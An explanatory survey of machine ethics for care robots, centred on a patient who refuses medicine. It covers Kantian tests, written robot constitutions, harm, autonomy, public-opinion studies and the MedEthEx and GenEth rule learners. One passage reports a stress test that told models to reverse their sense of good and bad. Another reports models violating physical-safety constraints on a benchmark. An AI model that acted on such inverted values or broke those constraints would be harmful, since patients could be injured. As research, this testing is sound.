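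Hooker and Kim apply the test to the programmer rather than the robot because they don't think the machine has duties of its own. For a programmer, asking what would happen if everyone did the same is less hypothetical than usual, since a manufacturer may install the same rule in thousands of robots.

A common objection to Kant is that he would forbid lying even to protect a refugee. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), Hooker replies that this lie passes the test. The lie is meant to keep the refugee's location from the authorities, and it would still do that if everyone lied and the authorities believed nobody. The lie about the vitamin is different because it works only if the patient believes it.

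The test is less helpful if the patient has dementia and forgets each conversation, because carers could all lie to such patients indefinitely and still be believed. Hooker and Kim's second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that interfere with another person's ethical plans. If the patient plans to eat her yoghurt only if it contains no medicine, hiding a tablet in it violates her autonomy. But they also hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent reasons behind it doesn't violate autonomy. If she is too confused to have a plan, only their third principle remains, which is to choose whichever permissible action produces the most welfare. Hiding the tablet might then be right, but the decision would rest on the kind of welfare calculation that deontology was supposed to constrain.

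The result also depends on how someone describes the plan. "Lie to this patient about this tablet on Tuesday" would pass, because one lie wouldn't destroy anyone's trust in carers. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late to meet his boss. This plan passes because the situation is rare. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real plan is to use it whenever being on time matters to him. The city would crack down if every driver did that, so this plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that still matches the person's reasons.

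This prevents people from adding irrelevant details to make a plan pass the test. It may be easier to apply to a coded robot than to a driver, because anyone with access to the program can read the conditions that trigger an action. But readers can't always tell from the conditions why the programmer chose them, and Hooker and Kim accept that humans still have to identify the plans to test.

Hooker and Kim also disagree with the Andersons about the refused medicine. When the medicine offers only a little extra comfort, the Andersons think that reporting the refusal violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim think it doesn't, because telling a supervisor doesn't stop her from doing anything she plans to do. She may prefer that the supervisor not know, but they don't count that preference as a plan. On their principles, the robot should probably report the refusal, since they assume that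 this does more good. If the report would cause her to lose privileges she planned to use, they would require her informed consent beforehand, with realistic alternatives to giving it.

This account of autonomy seems too narrow. A patient who knows that the robot reports every refusal may stop refusing, even if nobody takes a privilege away from her.

### Constitutions in plain English

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues thought machines would be unable to work directly with rules in ordinary language for the foreseeable future. Language models can now do this, so engineers can write rules in English and place them at the start of a model's instructions.

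Google DeepMind calls such a list a robot constitution. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. *AutoRT* (2024) used a constitution to limit which tasks a model could propose for robots. The constitution contained general rules inspired by Asimov, safety rules about unwanted tasks, and rules about the robot's body, such as the heaviest load it could lift. Another rule required the robot to follow any human command it received.

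People wrote that constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues thought this would miss many unusual dangers, so they had AI models generate rules from pictures. One model looked at a photograph of an ordinary room and proposed adding a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another model edited the picture to include it. The first model then described situations that might arise there and wrote rules to prevent harm, including one against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

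The team also automated the search for exceptions. A language model invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule to deal with it, and repeated this until it found no more cases. For Asimov's First Law, this led to an exception for minimising harm, which could allow the surgery.

To test the constitutions, the researchers gave a model a situation and a proposed instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They compared its answers with people's judgements about whether the instruction was undesirable. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. Because the test measured only judgements about instructions, it doesn't show what a robot would do at a bedside.

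One of the generated constitutions has 18 rules, and several apply to the refused medicine. The robot should always prioritise people's safety and well-being, which may favour asking again. It should obtain consent before acting, which favours leaving. It should also consult a supervisor about unfamiliar situations, which favours calling the nurse. The constitution doesn't define well-being, so the language model has to decide whether it includes having one's refusal respected.

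A longer constitution leaves less to the model's judgment. Another of the team's examples has 306 lines, including advice not to put fingers into small gaps. Sermanet and colleagues found that when they instructed the model to reverse its sense of good and bad, long, prescriptive constitutions held up better, while short ones depended more on the model's own values being good. The team intended all its constitutions for research only and recommended that people review and edit any constitution before using it.

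Models also break clear rules. *ARC* (2026) reports that in a later version of the benchmark, every major model violated its constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to consider physics, visual information and the limits of a robot's body together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which now have successors. Google DeepMind (2026) has since introduced another benchmark, which covers how robots deal with uncertainty and combines AI safety measures with traditional physical ones.

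Good scores on rule-following tests may not be enough either. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. A robot could try to follow a rule against leaving medicine within a child's reach and still leave it on a chair that a child can climb.

### What firm rules protect

Firm rules protect individuals from being outvoted the way the patient was by her anxious children in the JEREMY example. Giving autonomy a large numerical value doesn't provide the same protection. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that could please its shareholders by falsely testifying against an innocent manager and sending her to prison. If each shareholder gains one unit, a penalty of 2 protects her from one shareholder, but protecting her from 10,000 requires a penalty of 10,001. They see no reason for the value of her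 autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

People can also inspect rules before a robot acts on them. A patient could read the rule about refusals when she moves into a care home and object to it then. The Andersons argued in Scientific American that robots must be able to cite their principles when asked to justify their behaviour, or people won't feel comfortable with them. A coded rule makes this easy. A language model's explanation is less reliable, because the rule it contains may have had little to do with the model's choice.

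A rule against lying is valuable partly because it has no exceptions for the patient's own good, so she can believe the robot when it tells her what a tablet is. If the robot lied whenever it predicted a large enough benefit, she couldn't believe it even when it was telling the truth. A consequentialist can count this trust as a benefit too, but the robot would then have to estimate how much each lie would reduce it.

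### Conflicts, gaps and uncertainty

Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) describes a case where firm rules may not help. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, and the supervising doctor isn't available to approve it. The robot has a duty to relieve pain and a duty not to give drugs without approval. Standard deontic logic can't represent a real conflict between duties, because it doesn't allow an action to be both required and forbidden.

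A robot with only prohibitions could usually satisfy them all by doing nothing. That works only if causing harm is worse than allowing it, and it leaves the patient in pain. Designers could rank the duties in advance, as Asimov did, but any fixed ranking will sometimes treat a minor breach of one duty as worse than a serious breach of another. Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot stop and consult humans when its code doesn't determine what to do. This is sensible for most conflicts, but this one arises because the robot can't reach the doctor. The hospital would do better to put a second person on call than to look for a better rule.

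Designers also can't list every exception. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concedes that no training process will cover every situation a robot may meet. Hooker compares mistakes in an ethical program to ordinary software bugs, which programmers find and fix over time. The comparison is fair, but patients may discover the bugs before programmers do.

How a robot handles situations its rules don't cover may matter more than how many exceptions the rules list. Under Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal, the robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible, so a gap in the rules makes it stop. A robot allowed to do anything that no rule forbids would be free to act in the same situation. Stopping seems safer for a robot delivering medicine with nurses nearby, but not for one supporting a patient's weight.

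Duties are also hard to program when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with a duty never to harm patients should clearly withhold a drug that it knows will cause an allergic reaction. But almost any drug has some chance of harming someone, so a robot that avoided every risk would never give medicine. If designers allow risks below one in a thousand, they have to justify that number, probably by comparing the harm with the benefit.

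Deontologists can reply that they don't need certainty. Hooker and Kim judge plans by what a person can rationally believe, not by what turns out to be true. A patient who understands the risk of side effects from her medicine can also consent to it, but her consent doesn't cover risks to people the robot has never met. A deontological robot still needs thresholds for risk, though it can refuse to trade one patient's rights for many small benefits to others.

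The philosopher Ryan Tonkens objects instead that building a Kantian machine would break Kant's own principles. If the machine were a moral agent in Kant's sense, its makers would be creating a rational being merely as a means to their own purposes.

This would be a serious objection to building a full ethical agent and putting it to work in a care home, but it is a much weaker objection to a robot that only runs rules its programmers have tested. Hooker and Kim's robot isn't an agent in Kant's sense, so its makers don't wrong it by using it as a tool. They can't then claim to have built a Kantian agent, but a patient who refuses her medicine needs a robot that won't lie to her or force her to take it, and it doesn't have to be a Kantian agent to do that.

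## Beneficence, doing no harm and respect for a patient's autonomy

Nurses at a bedside usually work with narrower duties rather than choosing between Kant and utilitarianism. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles apply directly when a patient refuses a tablet. To avoid harming her, a robot has to know what could hurt her. To do her good, it needs some idea of what her good is. To respect her autonomy, it has to tell whether her refusal is informed and free. The Andersons' robot Nao uses numerical values for similar duties, but people supply those values, so Nao doesn't have to work out any of this itself.

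### Doing no harm

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, treat non-maleficence as the minimum that any healthcare robot must meet. On their account, it forbids a robot from directly causing harm, even to protect many other people, but is less strict about allowing harm. Asimov's First Law blurs this distinction by forbidding both. Giving aid belongs to beneficence, which can conflict with non-maleficence. For example, a risky operation to save a limb might benefit the patient greatly or injure her, and non-maleficence counts against trying it.

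If the robot forces the tablet on the patient and she chokes, it has caused harm, whereas it may only have allowed harm if it leaves and her infection gets worse. But Hutler and colleagues argue that a robot that has taken on a task can cause harm by failing to finish it. In their example, a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it causes the infection that follows because removing the sponge was part of its job.

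By the same reasoning, a medicine robot that skips a dose causes whatever harm results. It is less clear whether the robot causes harm if it leaves after the patient refuses a dose. It has finished its task if that task was to offer the medicine, but not if it was to make sure she takes it. The person who writes the task description therefore helps to decide whether leaving counts as harming her.

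Hutler and colleagues use the term "sphere of responsibility" for the range of harms that a robot is responsible for. Here "responsible" means only that the robot is the relevant cause, not that anyone should blame it. The sphere depends on the robot's task and abilities, so a robot that can't climb stairs has no duty to prevent a fall upstairs. A robot might be responsible for stopping a young child from swallowing a small object. It may not be responsible for harms that a competent adult risks through her own choices, because people should be able to make those choices and take responsibility for them. On that view, an infection that follows an informed refusal falls outside the robot's sphere. But the robot might still be responsible for reporting signs that the patient is mentally unwell, which can include a refusal.

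*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* (DeGrazia and Millum, 2021) gives a different account of harm, on which you harm someone if and only if you make her worse off than she would have been without your intervention. A robot that accepts a patient's refusal of a drug and leaves doesn't harm her on this account, since she is no worse off than if it had never come. But suppose the care home bought the robot to replace a nurse who would have noticed that the patient had misheard the drug's name. The home's decision to replace the nurse has then made the patient worse off, and checking each of the robot's actions would not reveal this.

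To predict harm, the robot needs a catalogue of what can hurt whom. Hutler and colleagues call this a harm ontology, and one of them is building it as a network of linked facts. Camera software identifies the objects in a room and their features, as well as the people and their vulnerabilities. The network then links features to vulnerabilities. A penicillin tablet on a bedside table, for example, is harmless to most people but dangerous to a patient with an allergy. If a patient refuses the tablet, the robot may therefore need to take it away to protect an allergic patient in the next bed.

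The catalogue should also cover harms to people's finances, feelings, dignity and reputation, which will be much harder to detect. A camera can detect a walking stick that a robot is about to knock over, but it can't easily show that a patient would hate her visitors to know she has refused an antidepressant. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the catalogue.

Even a complete catalogue would not enable a robot to identify which damage matters morally. A surgeon's incision is an accepted part of an operation, though it would be an injury almost anywhere else. Accidentally nicking an artery during the operation is a harm. Hutler and colleagues want the surgical robot to recognise that a flawed cut is a harm in this setting and the planned one is not. They don't want it to weigh the incision against the benefits, as a doctor might when recommending surgery.

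Much the same is true of an injection. The needle prick is part of the treatment if the patient has agreed to it, but an injury if she has refused. A robot therefore can't apply even the rule against causing harm without knowing whether she consents.

### Whose idea of the patient's good

Suppose an 85-year-old refuses a water tablet prescribed for her heart because it would keep her near a toilet during her granddaughter's wedding. A robot that has only her medical record will consider her heart but not the wedding. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, ask whether a robot should measure wellbeing only in years of life or also include its psychological, social and economic aspects. They also worry that a robot programmed to promote a patient's good might try to stop a surgeon from operating on her, or deceive her about a terminal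 illness.

Help becomes paternalism when it overrides or bypasses a person's decision for her own good. Telling a patient that a tablet will ease her breathing helps her decide whether to take it, while hiding it in her yoghurt takes that decision away. Reminders are harder to classify. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that can respond to a missed dose by reporting it immediately, doing nothing, or reminding the resident again. It presents the reminder as supporting both wellbeing and autonomy, because the resident is still free to choose.

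That is plausible for a second reminder, which might reach someone distracted by the television. A tenth reminder probably works by wearing the patient down. A designer could ask whether the robot would stop if she said no. If it would stop only when she said yes, it is doing more than reminding her.

People involved in elder care seem to want robots to encourage residents without taking over. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one relative said of a robot that reminds residents about therapy that it "should motivate but not decide". All the groups in the study put residents' autonomy ahead of care. But caregivers' support for autonomy may weaken as the risk grows. They were less willing to let a resident walk back to her room alone, because staff might be unable to find her afterwards, and one said that safety came first in that case.

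*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes a sharper disagreement. Participants in one study it cites felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients. According to another source it cites, the robot should be a neutral third party that gets people to do things they need to do but don't want to, such as taking medicine. A robot in that role isn't neutral, because it acts on the doctor's view of what the patient needs.

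### Whether the refusal is her own decision

Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, summarises Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for an autonomous choice: a normal chooser must act intentionally, with understanding, and without internal or external influences that control the action. A patient who knocks the cup over in her sleep hasn't refused anything, because she didn't act intentionally. If she is awake and says no, her refusal is autonomous only if she understands the decision, nobody else controls it, and it is free of inner constraints such as overwhelming pain or a delusion.

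Understanding is the easiest of these for a robot to check. It could ask the patient to explain in her own words what the tablet is for and what might happen without it, and a language model could compare her answer with the facts. This would catch a patient who misheard the drug's name. But some people can repeat an explanation without believing it applies to them, and someone with speech damaged by a stroke may fail the test despite understanding the explanation.

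A robot could observe some outside pressure, such as a son answering every question for his mother, but not what he said to her on the telephone yesterday. The robot's own reports may also put pressure on her to accept. If she gives in, the robot would probably record a success, and designers who check for autonomy only when a patient refuses would never notice the pressure.

Inner constraints are the hardest to observe. Facial expression and heart rate can suggest that a patient is in pain, and the robot can ask her whether she is. But pain doesn't necessarily control her decision, and it may be a good reason to refuse to be moved. To identify a delusion, the robot would have to know that the patient's belief is false and know something about why she holds it.

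Hutler and colleagues doubt that robots should make these judgements at all. The Andersons proposed that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous. Hutler and colleagues accept this principle for human staff, but they think we may not want a robot to decide whether a patient is autonomous, let alone challenge her. They compare robots to search-and-rescue dogs, which could perhaps learn to save children before adults but shouldn't decide whose life has priority.

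A medicine robot could use similarly simple signs. It might call a nurse whenever a patient who refuses a tablet can't say what it is for or gives a reason she has never given before. The nurse would then judge whether the refusal is autonomous. Until the nurse arrives, the robot should usually withhold the medicine, because staff can give a dose late but can't take it back. A short delay would be dangerous with a few drugs, so a nurse should probably bring those herself.

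Walker thinks medical ethics should respect the autonomous person rather than judge the autonomy of each choice she makes. On this view, a competent patient wouldn't have to pass a test every evening before anyone accepted her refusal. This would make the robot's job easier, because it could start from what the staff know about the patient. Walker's approach works less well for a patient whose competence changes during the day.

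### Three difficult refusals

A patient might say that the staff have poisoned her tablets. She can explain what the drug is for and nobody is pressing her to refuse it, so she meets the first two conditions. If she is deluded, she fails the third. But hospitals sometimes give people the wrong tablets, and a patient who has noticed such a mistake may sound much the same, so the robot should check the drug against the prescription and then call a nurse. Even if the nurse confirms the delusion, the robot shouldn't force the patient to take the tablets. A doctor still has to judge whether she can make this decision and what the law allows, and force could confirm her fear.

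A second patient refuses a capsule because its shell contains pork gelatine. She understands the consequences, her refusal fits values she has held for years, and she would accept the same drug in another form. A program that looked for beliefs without medical support might still flag both patients. The robot could record the second patient's understanding, her values and the forms she would accept, and ask the pharmacist for an alternative.

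A religious reason for refusing treatment doesn't settle whether to respect the refusal, though. If a patient heard a voice this morning telling her to stop all her medicines, the voice may be a symptom of illness. If her husband does all the talking about her faith, a nurse may need to speak to her alone.

The third patient has dementia and is usually clear in the morning but confused by evening. At nine in the morning she agrees to take her evening tablet, but at eight that night she refuses it because she thinks the robot is a burglar. If the robot stores her competence as a single yes or no, it will be wrong for part of every day. A robot that is always present could record when she is usually clear, and the doctor could move the dose to the morning. If the dose has to stay in the evening, her agreement that morning is good evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't justify holding her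 down to make her take it.

It would be more troubling if the reverse were true, and she refused the tablet in the morning, for good reasons, but swallowed whatever anyone offered her at night. A robot that had learned when she was most cooperative would offer it at night and override the only competent decision she had made. The record that helps staff respect her wishes would also make it easy to get around them.

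*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) quotes one caregiver who recommended robots that help patients in bed, as long as staff obtained consent from the patient or, if she had dementia, from a family member. Relying on a relative's consent is reasonable when the patient can never make the decision herself, but it would be wrong to let it replace the views of a patient who can give them every morning.

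There is also a reason to ask for consent from patients who can't make an autonomous decision. *Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, argues that robots and human nurses must obtain consent before giving care because care without it can reduce a patient's dignity, and these losses add up. The confused patient's "no" may not determine what care she receives, but ignoring it night after night would still wrong her.

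### How people judge robots that override a refusal

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, began by interviewing 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. An interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many residents thought so much about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some found the idea worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because they could at least ask her for a reason.

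The team then ran four experiments. In each, people read a story set in 2035 about a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse was a human or a robot, and either forced the patient to take the medicine or defied the doctor. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate the nurse's decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

| Participants | What else varied | How people rated a robot that used force, compared with a human nurse who did |
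|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 points lower |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 lower if incompetent |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day from a sudden illness | 0.56 lower if the patient lived, 0.70 lower if the patient died |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI system | Lower, with no clear difference between the two kinds of doctor |

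When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally rated the robot and the human about equally. They disapproved of force more when a robot used it than when a human did, and this difference appeared in all four experiments, so it seems fairly reliable.

The meaning of the ratings is less certain. In the story, the patient is in involuntary treatment, and the nurse's experience or the robot's database indicates that the medicine isn't essential. People might be more willing to accept force if the medicine would save the patient's life. Respecting the refusal also meant disobeying the doctor, so the ratings may partly reflect approval of robots that can question an order. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's views of care robots depended on the patient's condition and on whether the robot repeated its request or used force.

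*Ethics 4.0* uses a story closer to ordinary bedside care. The patient has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant, and nobody forces her to take it. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight versions. The nurse was human or robotic, stressed either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it, and then either accepted the refusal or told the patient she would have to take it.

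Respecting the refusal raised moral acceptance from 4.54 to 5.16 on a seven-point scale, and raised warmth much more, from 3.39 to 4.88. Insisting slightly raised ratings of competence, from 4.83 to 5.14, and trustworthiness, from 5.11 to 5.37. The gain in trustworthiness appeared only when the nurse had stressed the benefits of the medicine. Participants held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), whichever decision they had read about.

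Unlike the Finnish study by Laakasuo and colleagues, *Ethics 4.0* found no extra disapproval of a robot that overrode the patient. This is most likely because the robot in *Ethics 4.0* only spoke, whereas the Finnish one used force. The *Ethics 4.0* participants were also a convenience sample, and only 11.5 per cent had ever needed care themselves.

A reader poll suggests that people's views on whether a care robot should obey an unhealthy request also depend on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses about two patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, and her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack is severely obese, has had a stroke and asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer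 than half thought so if someone else owned it. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

As with the painkiller, a right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle Emma to whisky. But the robot does what she can no longer do with her own hands, so its refusal controls her in a way that a shopkeeper's would not. Her craving might also constrain her choice, which would weaken the case for obeying her. Who owns the robot doesn't settle either issue. One respondent suggested that the patient and her doctor should program the robot together, which would at least let Emma decide while sober.

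These studies measure what people accept, and people can accept things that are wrong. In the Helsinki experiment, for example, participants rated the nurse's decision lower when the patient died the next day, although the story gave no link between the decision and the death. An unrelated death can't make an earlier decision worse, so the lower ratings reflected something other than the decision's merits.

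Public opinion still matters, partly because patients may avoid a robot they find frightening, however good its principles are. Hutler and colleagues also argue that society should settle some trade-offs through democratic institutions, and they see research into people's values as a useful first step. But a majority vote for forced medication wouldn't remove a patient's right to refuse it.

### The objection from care ethics

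The care ethicist Joan Tronto would object to starting with general principles. As Pirni and colleagues explain, she thinks they are too broad to justify what a carer does in a particular situation. A nurse can't tell from the principle "respect autonomy" whether a patient who pushes away a cup of medicine is refusing it or has a sore throat. A good carer finds out by paying attention to the patient, and then watches how she responds to the help.

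Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the design of care robots, draws four values from Tronto: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness, which lets the person receiving care guide it. A robot could act on these to some extent. If a patient didn't want a tablet, it might ask why, learn that swallowing hurts and request a syrup, so that nobody had to decide whether her health outweighed her autonomy. It might check later whether the syrup was easier to take.

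Many refusals probably have an answer like this, and a robot that went straight to weighing principles would miss it. But some patients understand the medicine, can swallow it easily and still don't want it. An attentive robot can establish that such a patient means what she says, but it still needs a principle to decide whether to leave, ask again or call someone.

Parviainen and Pirhonen raise a different doubt. They argue that robots can take care of older patients but can't care about them. Pirni and colleagues agree that robots lack empathy, and suggest giving them two "orientative" principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which would guide a robot's conduct without dictating it. Autonomy in their sense includes concern for other people's autonomy, and vulnerability reflects everyone's dependence on others. Neither principle may take priority, even in an extreme conflict. The robot would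 learn the details by adjusting its behaviour when people approved or disapproved.

This would stop designers from treating the patient as only a set of wishes or only a body to keep healthy. But it gives them little help when she firmly refuses, because her wishes are a reason for the robot to leave and her dependence on others may be a reason for it to stay. Pirni and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and leave turning it into design requirements for later work. Learning from approval doesn't solve the problem, because the patient may approve when the robot leaves and her daughter may approve when it persists. The robot would need a rule about whose approval counts for more, which would be the kind of general principle that Tronto distrusts.

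## Learning from ethicists' verdicts how to weigh conflicting principles

Ross thought a stronger duty can override a weaker one, but he left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger in each case. A programmer can't turn that intuition into an instruction. But ethicists agree about many individual cases, and a program may be able to infer a general rule from their verdicts. Anderson and colleagues tried this in 2006 with a program called MedEthEx, after giving up on their utilitarian program, JEREMY.

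MedEthEx advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has turned down a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Nobody may force the treatment on the patient, so the program excludes that option. It weighs non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, but not justice.

### Three scales and four cases

Someone first has to score both actions on each duty. The scores have fixed meanings:

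| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | It will probably improve the patient's life significantly | The worker follows a wish she believes is fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve the patient's life somewhat | The worker follows a wish she believes is not fully autonomous |
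| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve the patient's life | Not used |
| −1 | It will probably cause some avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | It will probably cause severe avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly | Not used |

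Three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and two kinds of refusal (fully autonomous or not) make 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. They took the verdicts from the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the ethicist on their own team.

In the first case, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The ethicists would accept his refusal. In the second, a patient has a virus that will pass by itself, and he refuses medicine for the symptoms because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. They would accept this refusal too, since the medicine would do him little good.

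The ethicists would try again in both the third and fourth cases. In the third, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and he refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. In the fourth, a man refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. Other people's reactions to the growth have damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed.

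The program works with the differences between the two actions. Each set of three numbers below gives non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Refused treatment | Accept | Try again | Right action | Right action minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (−2, −2, 2) | (2, 2, −1) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Medicine for symptoms | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
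| Chemotherapy | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Surgery | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

### The rule that MedEthEx learned

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns if-then rules from examples marked true or false. Each verdict supplies one true example and one false one. In the antibiotic case, the true example is "accepting is better than trying again", and the false example is the same statement with the actions swapped.

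The program takes a true example and looks for minimum differences that this example meets but no false example does. These minimums become one line of the rule. The program then adds lines for any true examples left out, until the rule covers every true example and no false one.

It learned four lines. Subtract the second action's scores from the first's, and call the differences $\Delta n$ for non-maleficence, $\Delta b$ for beneficence and $\Delta a$ for autonomy. The first action is better if any one of these lines holds:

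1. $\Delta a \geq 3$
2. $\Delta n \geq -1$, $\Delta b \geq -3$ and $\Delta a \geq -1$
3. $\Delta n \geq 1$ and $\Delta a \geq -2$
4. $\Delta b \geq 3$ and $\Delta a \geq -2$

For the religious refusal, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, 3). Accepting is much worse for the man's health, but the 3 for autonomy satisfies line 1, so the program recommends accepting. The reverse subtraction gives (4, 4, −3), which satisfies no line because none allows a loss of more than 2 on autonomy.

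For the cancer refusal, subtracting the values for accepting from those for trying again gives (2, 2, −2). This satisfies line 3, so the program recommends trying again. The reverse subtraction gives (−2, −2, 2), which satisfies none of the lines.

The rule also gives the expected answer in the 14 cases that the program hadn't seen. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the worker should always accept it. If it isn't, the answer depends on what the patient stands to lose:

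| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues state this as a rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. They think this supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, since even moderate harm justifies a challenge but losing a moderate benefit doesn't.

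The verdict on the false rumours is open to question. The scale counts any further attempt to change the patient's mind as a violation of autonomy, even if the doctor only wants to tell him that the rumours are untrue. But a patient needs accurate information to make an autonomous decision, so correcting the mistake could respect his autonomy more than leaving it uncorrected. The same is true of a patient who refuses a tablet because she misheard its name. The ethicists had fixed the scale before the program started to learn, so it couldn't have discovered this.

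### Why fixed weights don't work

Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results can't reproduce the verdicts on these scales, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. Suppose the weights are $n$, $b$ and $a$, all positive. The religious refusal requires $3a > 4(n+b)$, and the cancer refusal requires $n+b > a$. The second condition makes $4(n+b)$ larger than $4a$, so $3a$ would have to be larger than $4a$, which is impossible for positive $a$.

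In 2012, Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn nevertheless built a moral reasoner that uses a weighted sum. For each possible action, it multiplies how far the action serves each moral goal by that goal's importance, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. They reported that its decisions matched those of expert ethicists in medical cases.

A weighted sum can reproduce MedEthEx's verdicts if a fully autonomous refusal scores much higher than a partly autonomous one. For example, weights of 1.5 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts if a fully autonomous refusal gave accepting a lead of 10 on autonomy instead of 3. (These numbers are invented, not Pontier and Hoorn's.) The designer would then have built autonomy's priority into the scale, whereas MedEthEx learned it from a case.

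### The same rule in a different dilemma

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the rule works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. Further arithmetic, also not theirs, suggests it wouldn't.

Suppose a robot can bring a drug as a tablet or a syrup, and a designer scores the tablet one point lower than the syrup on non-maleficence, three lower on beneficence and one lower on autonomy. The tablet is worse on every duty, but its differences from the syrup, (−1, −3, −1), just meet the minimums in line 2, so the rule favours the tablet. The syrup's differences from the tablet, (1, 3, 1), also meet those minimums, so the rule favours the syrup as well. Line 2 alone favours both options in this way for 63 of the 729 possible combinations of differences, one of which is an exact tie.

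This can't happen in the original dilemma. Accepting a refusal always scores 1 or 2 on autonomy and trying again always scores −1, so the two actions never differ by only one point. The minimums in line 2 are loose because the program didn't need to tighten them further. Anderson and colleagues admit that the area this line covers is "somewhat speculative", and they propose that the program correct the line when someone finds a counterexample. The tablet and the syrup would serve as one, but someone has to think of such a case before a robot encounters it.

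The rule would fail more dangerously in a robot that decides whether to report a patient's refusal to take medicine. Hooker and Kim illustrate that dilemma with autonomy scores of −2 for telling the overseer and +2 for not telling. Not telling then scores 4 points higher on autonomy, which always satisfies line 1, and telling can't satisfy any line. A robot that used MedEthEx's rule with these scores would never call a nurse, even if the patient would die without the drug.

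### GenEth

The Andersons' solution is to learn a separate rule for each kind of dilemma. Their program, *GenEth*, does this through a dialogue with an ethicist, starting without a list of duties (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). The ethicist describes a case, says which of two actions is right, and names the features that matter, such as harm. The program then infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the right action and a duty to minimise any feature present in the wrong one.

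GenEth also checks the ethicist's verdicts for contradictions. Suppose she enters two cases in which a patient refuses the same painkiller, and gives them the same scores, but would accept one refusal and challenge the other. The program flags the two verdicts as contradictory. She then has to name a difference she left out, perhaps that one patient is confused, or use a finer scale, or change one of the verdicts. This may be the most useful part of the method, because it would help a committee of ethicists even if nobody built the robot.

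The rules can still be too loose. GenEth used six cases to learn a rule for cars that can take over from their drivers. One line of the rule favours whichever action better keeps the car in its lane, and another favours whichever better prevents imminent harm to people. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the first line favours staying and the second favours swerving. When two actions each beat the other, GenEth treats them as equally good, so the car could do either. Anderson and Anderson don't discuss this example, but they say the rule doesn't cover everything such a car might face, and they expect more cases to improve it.

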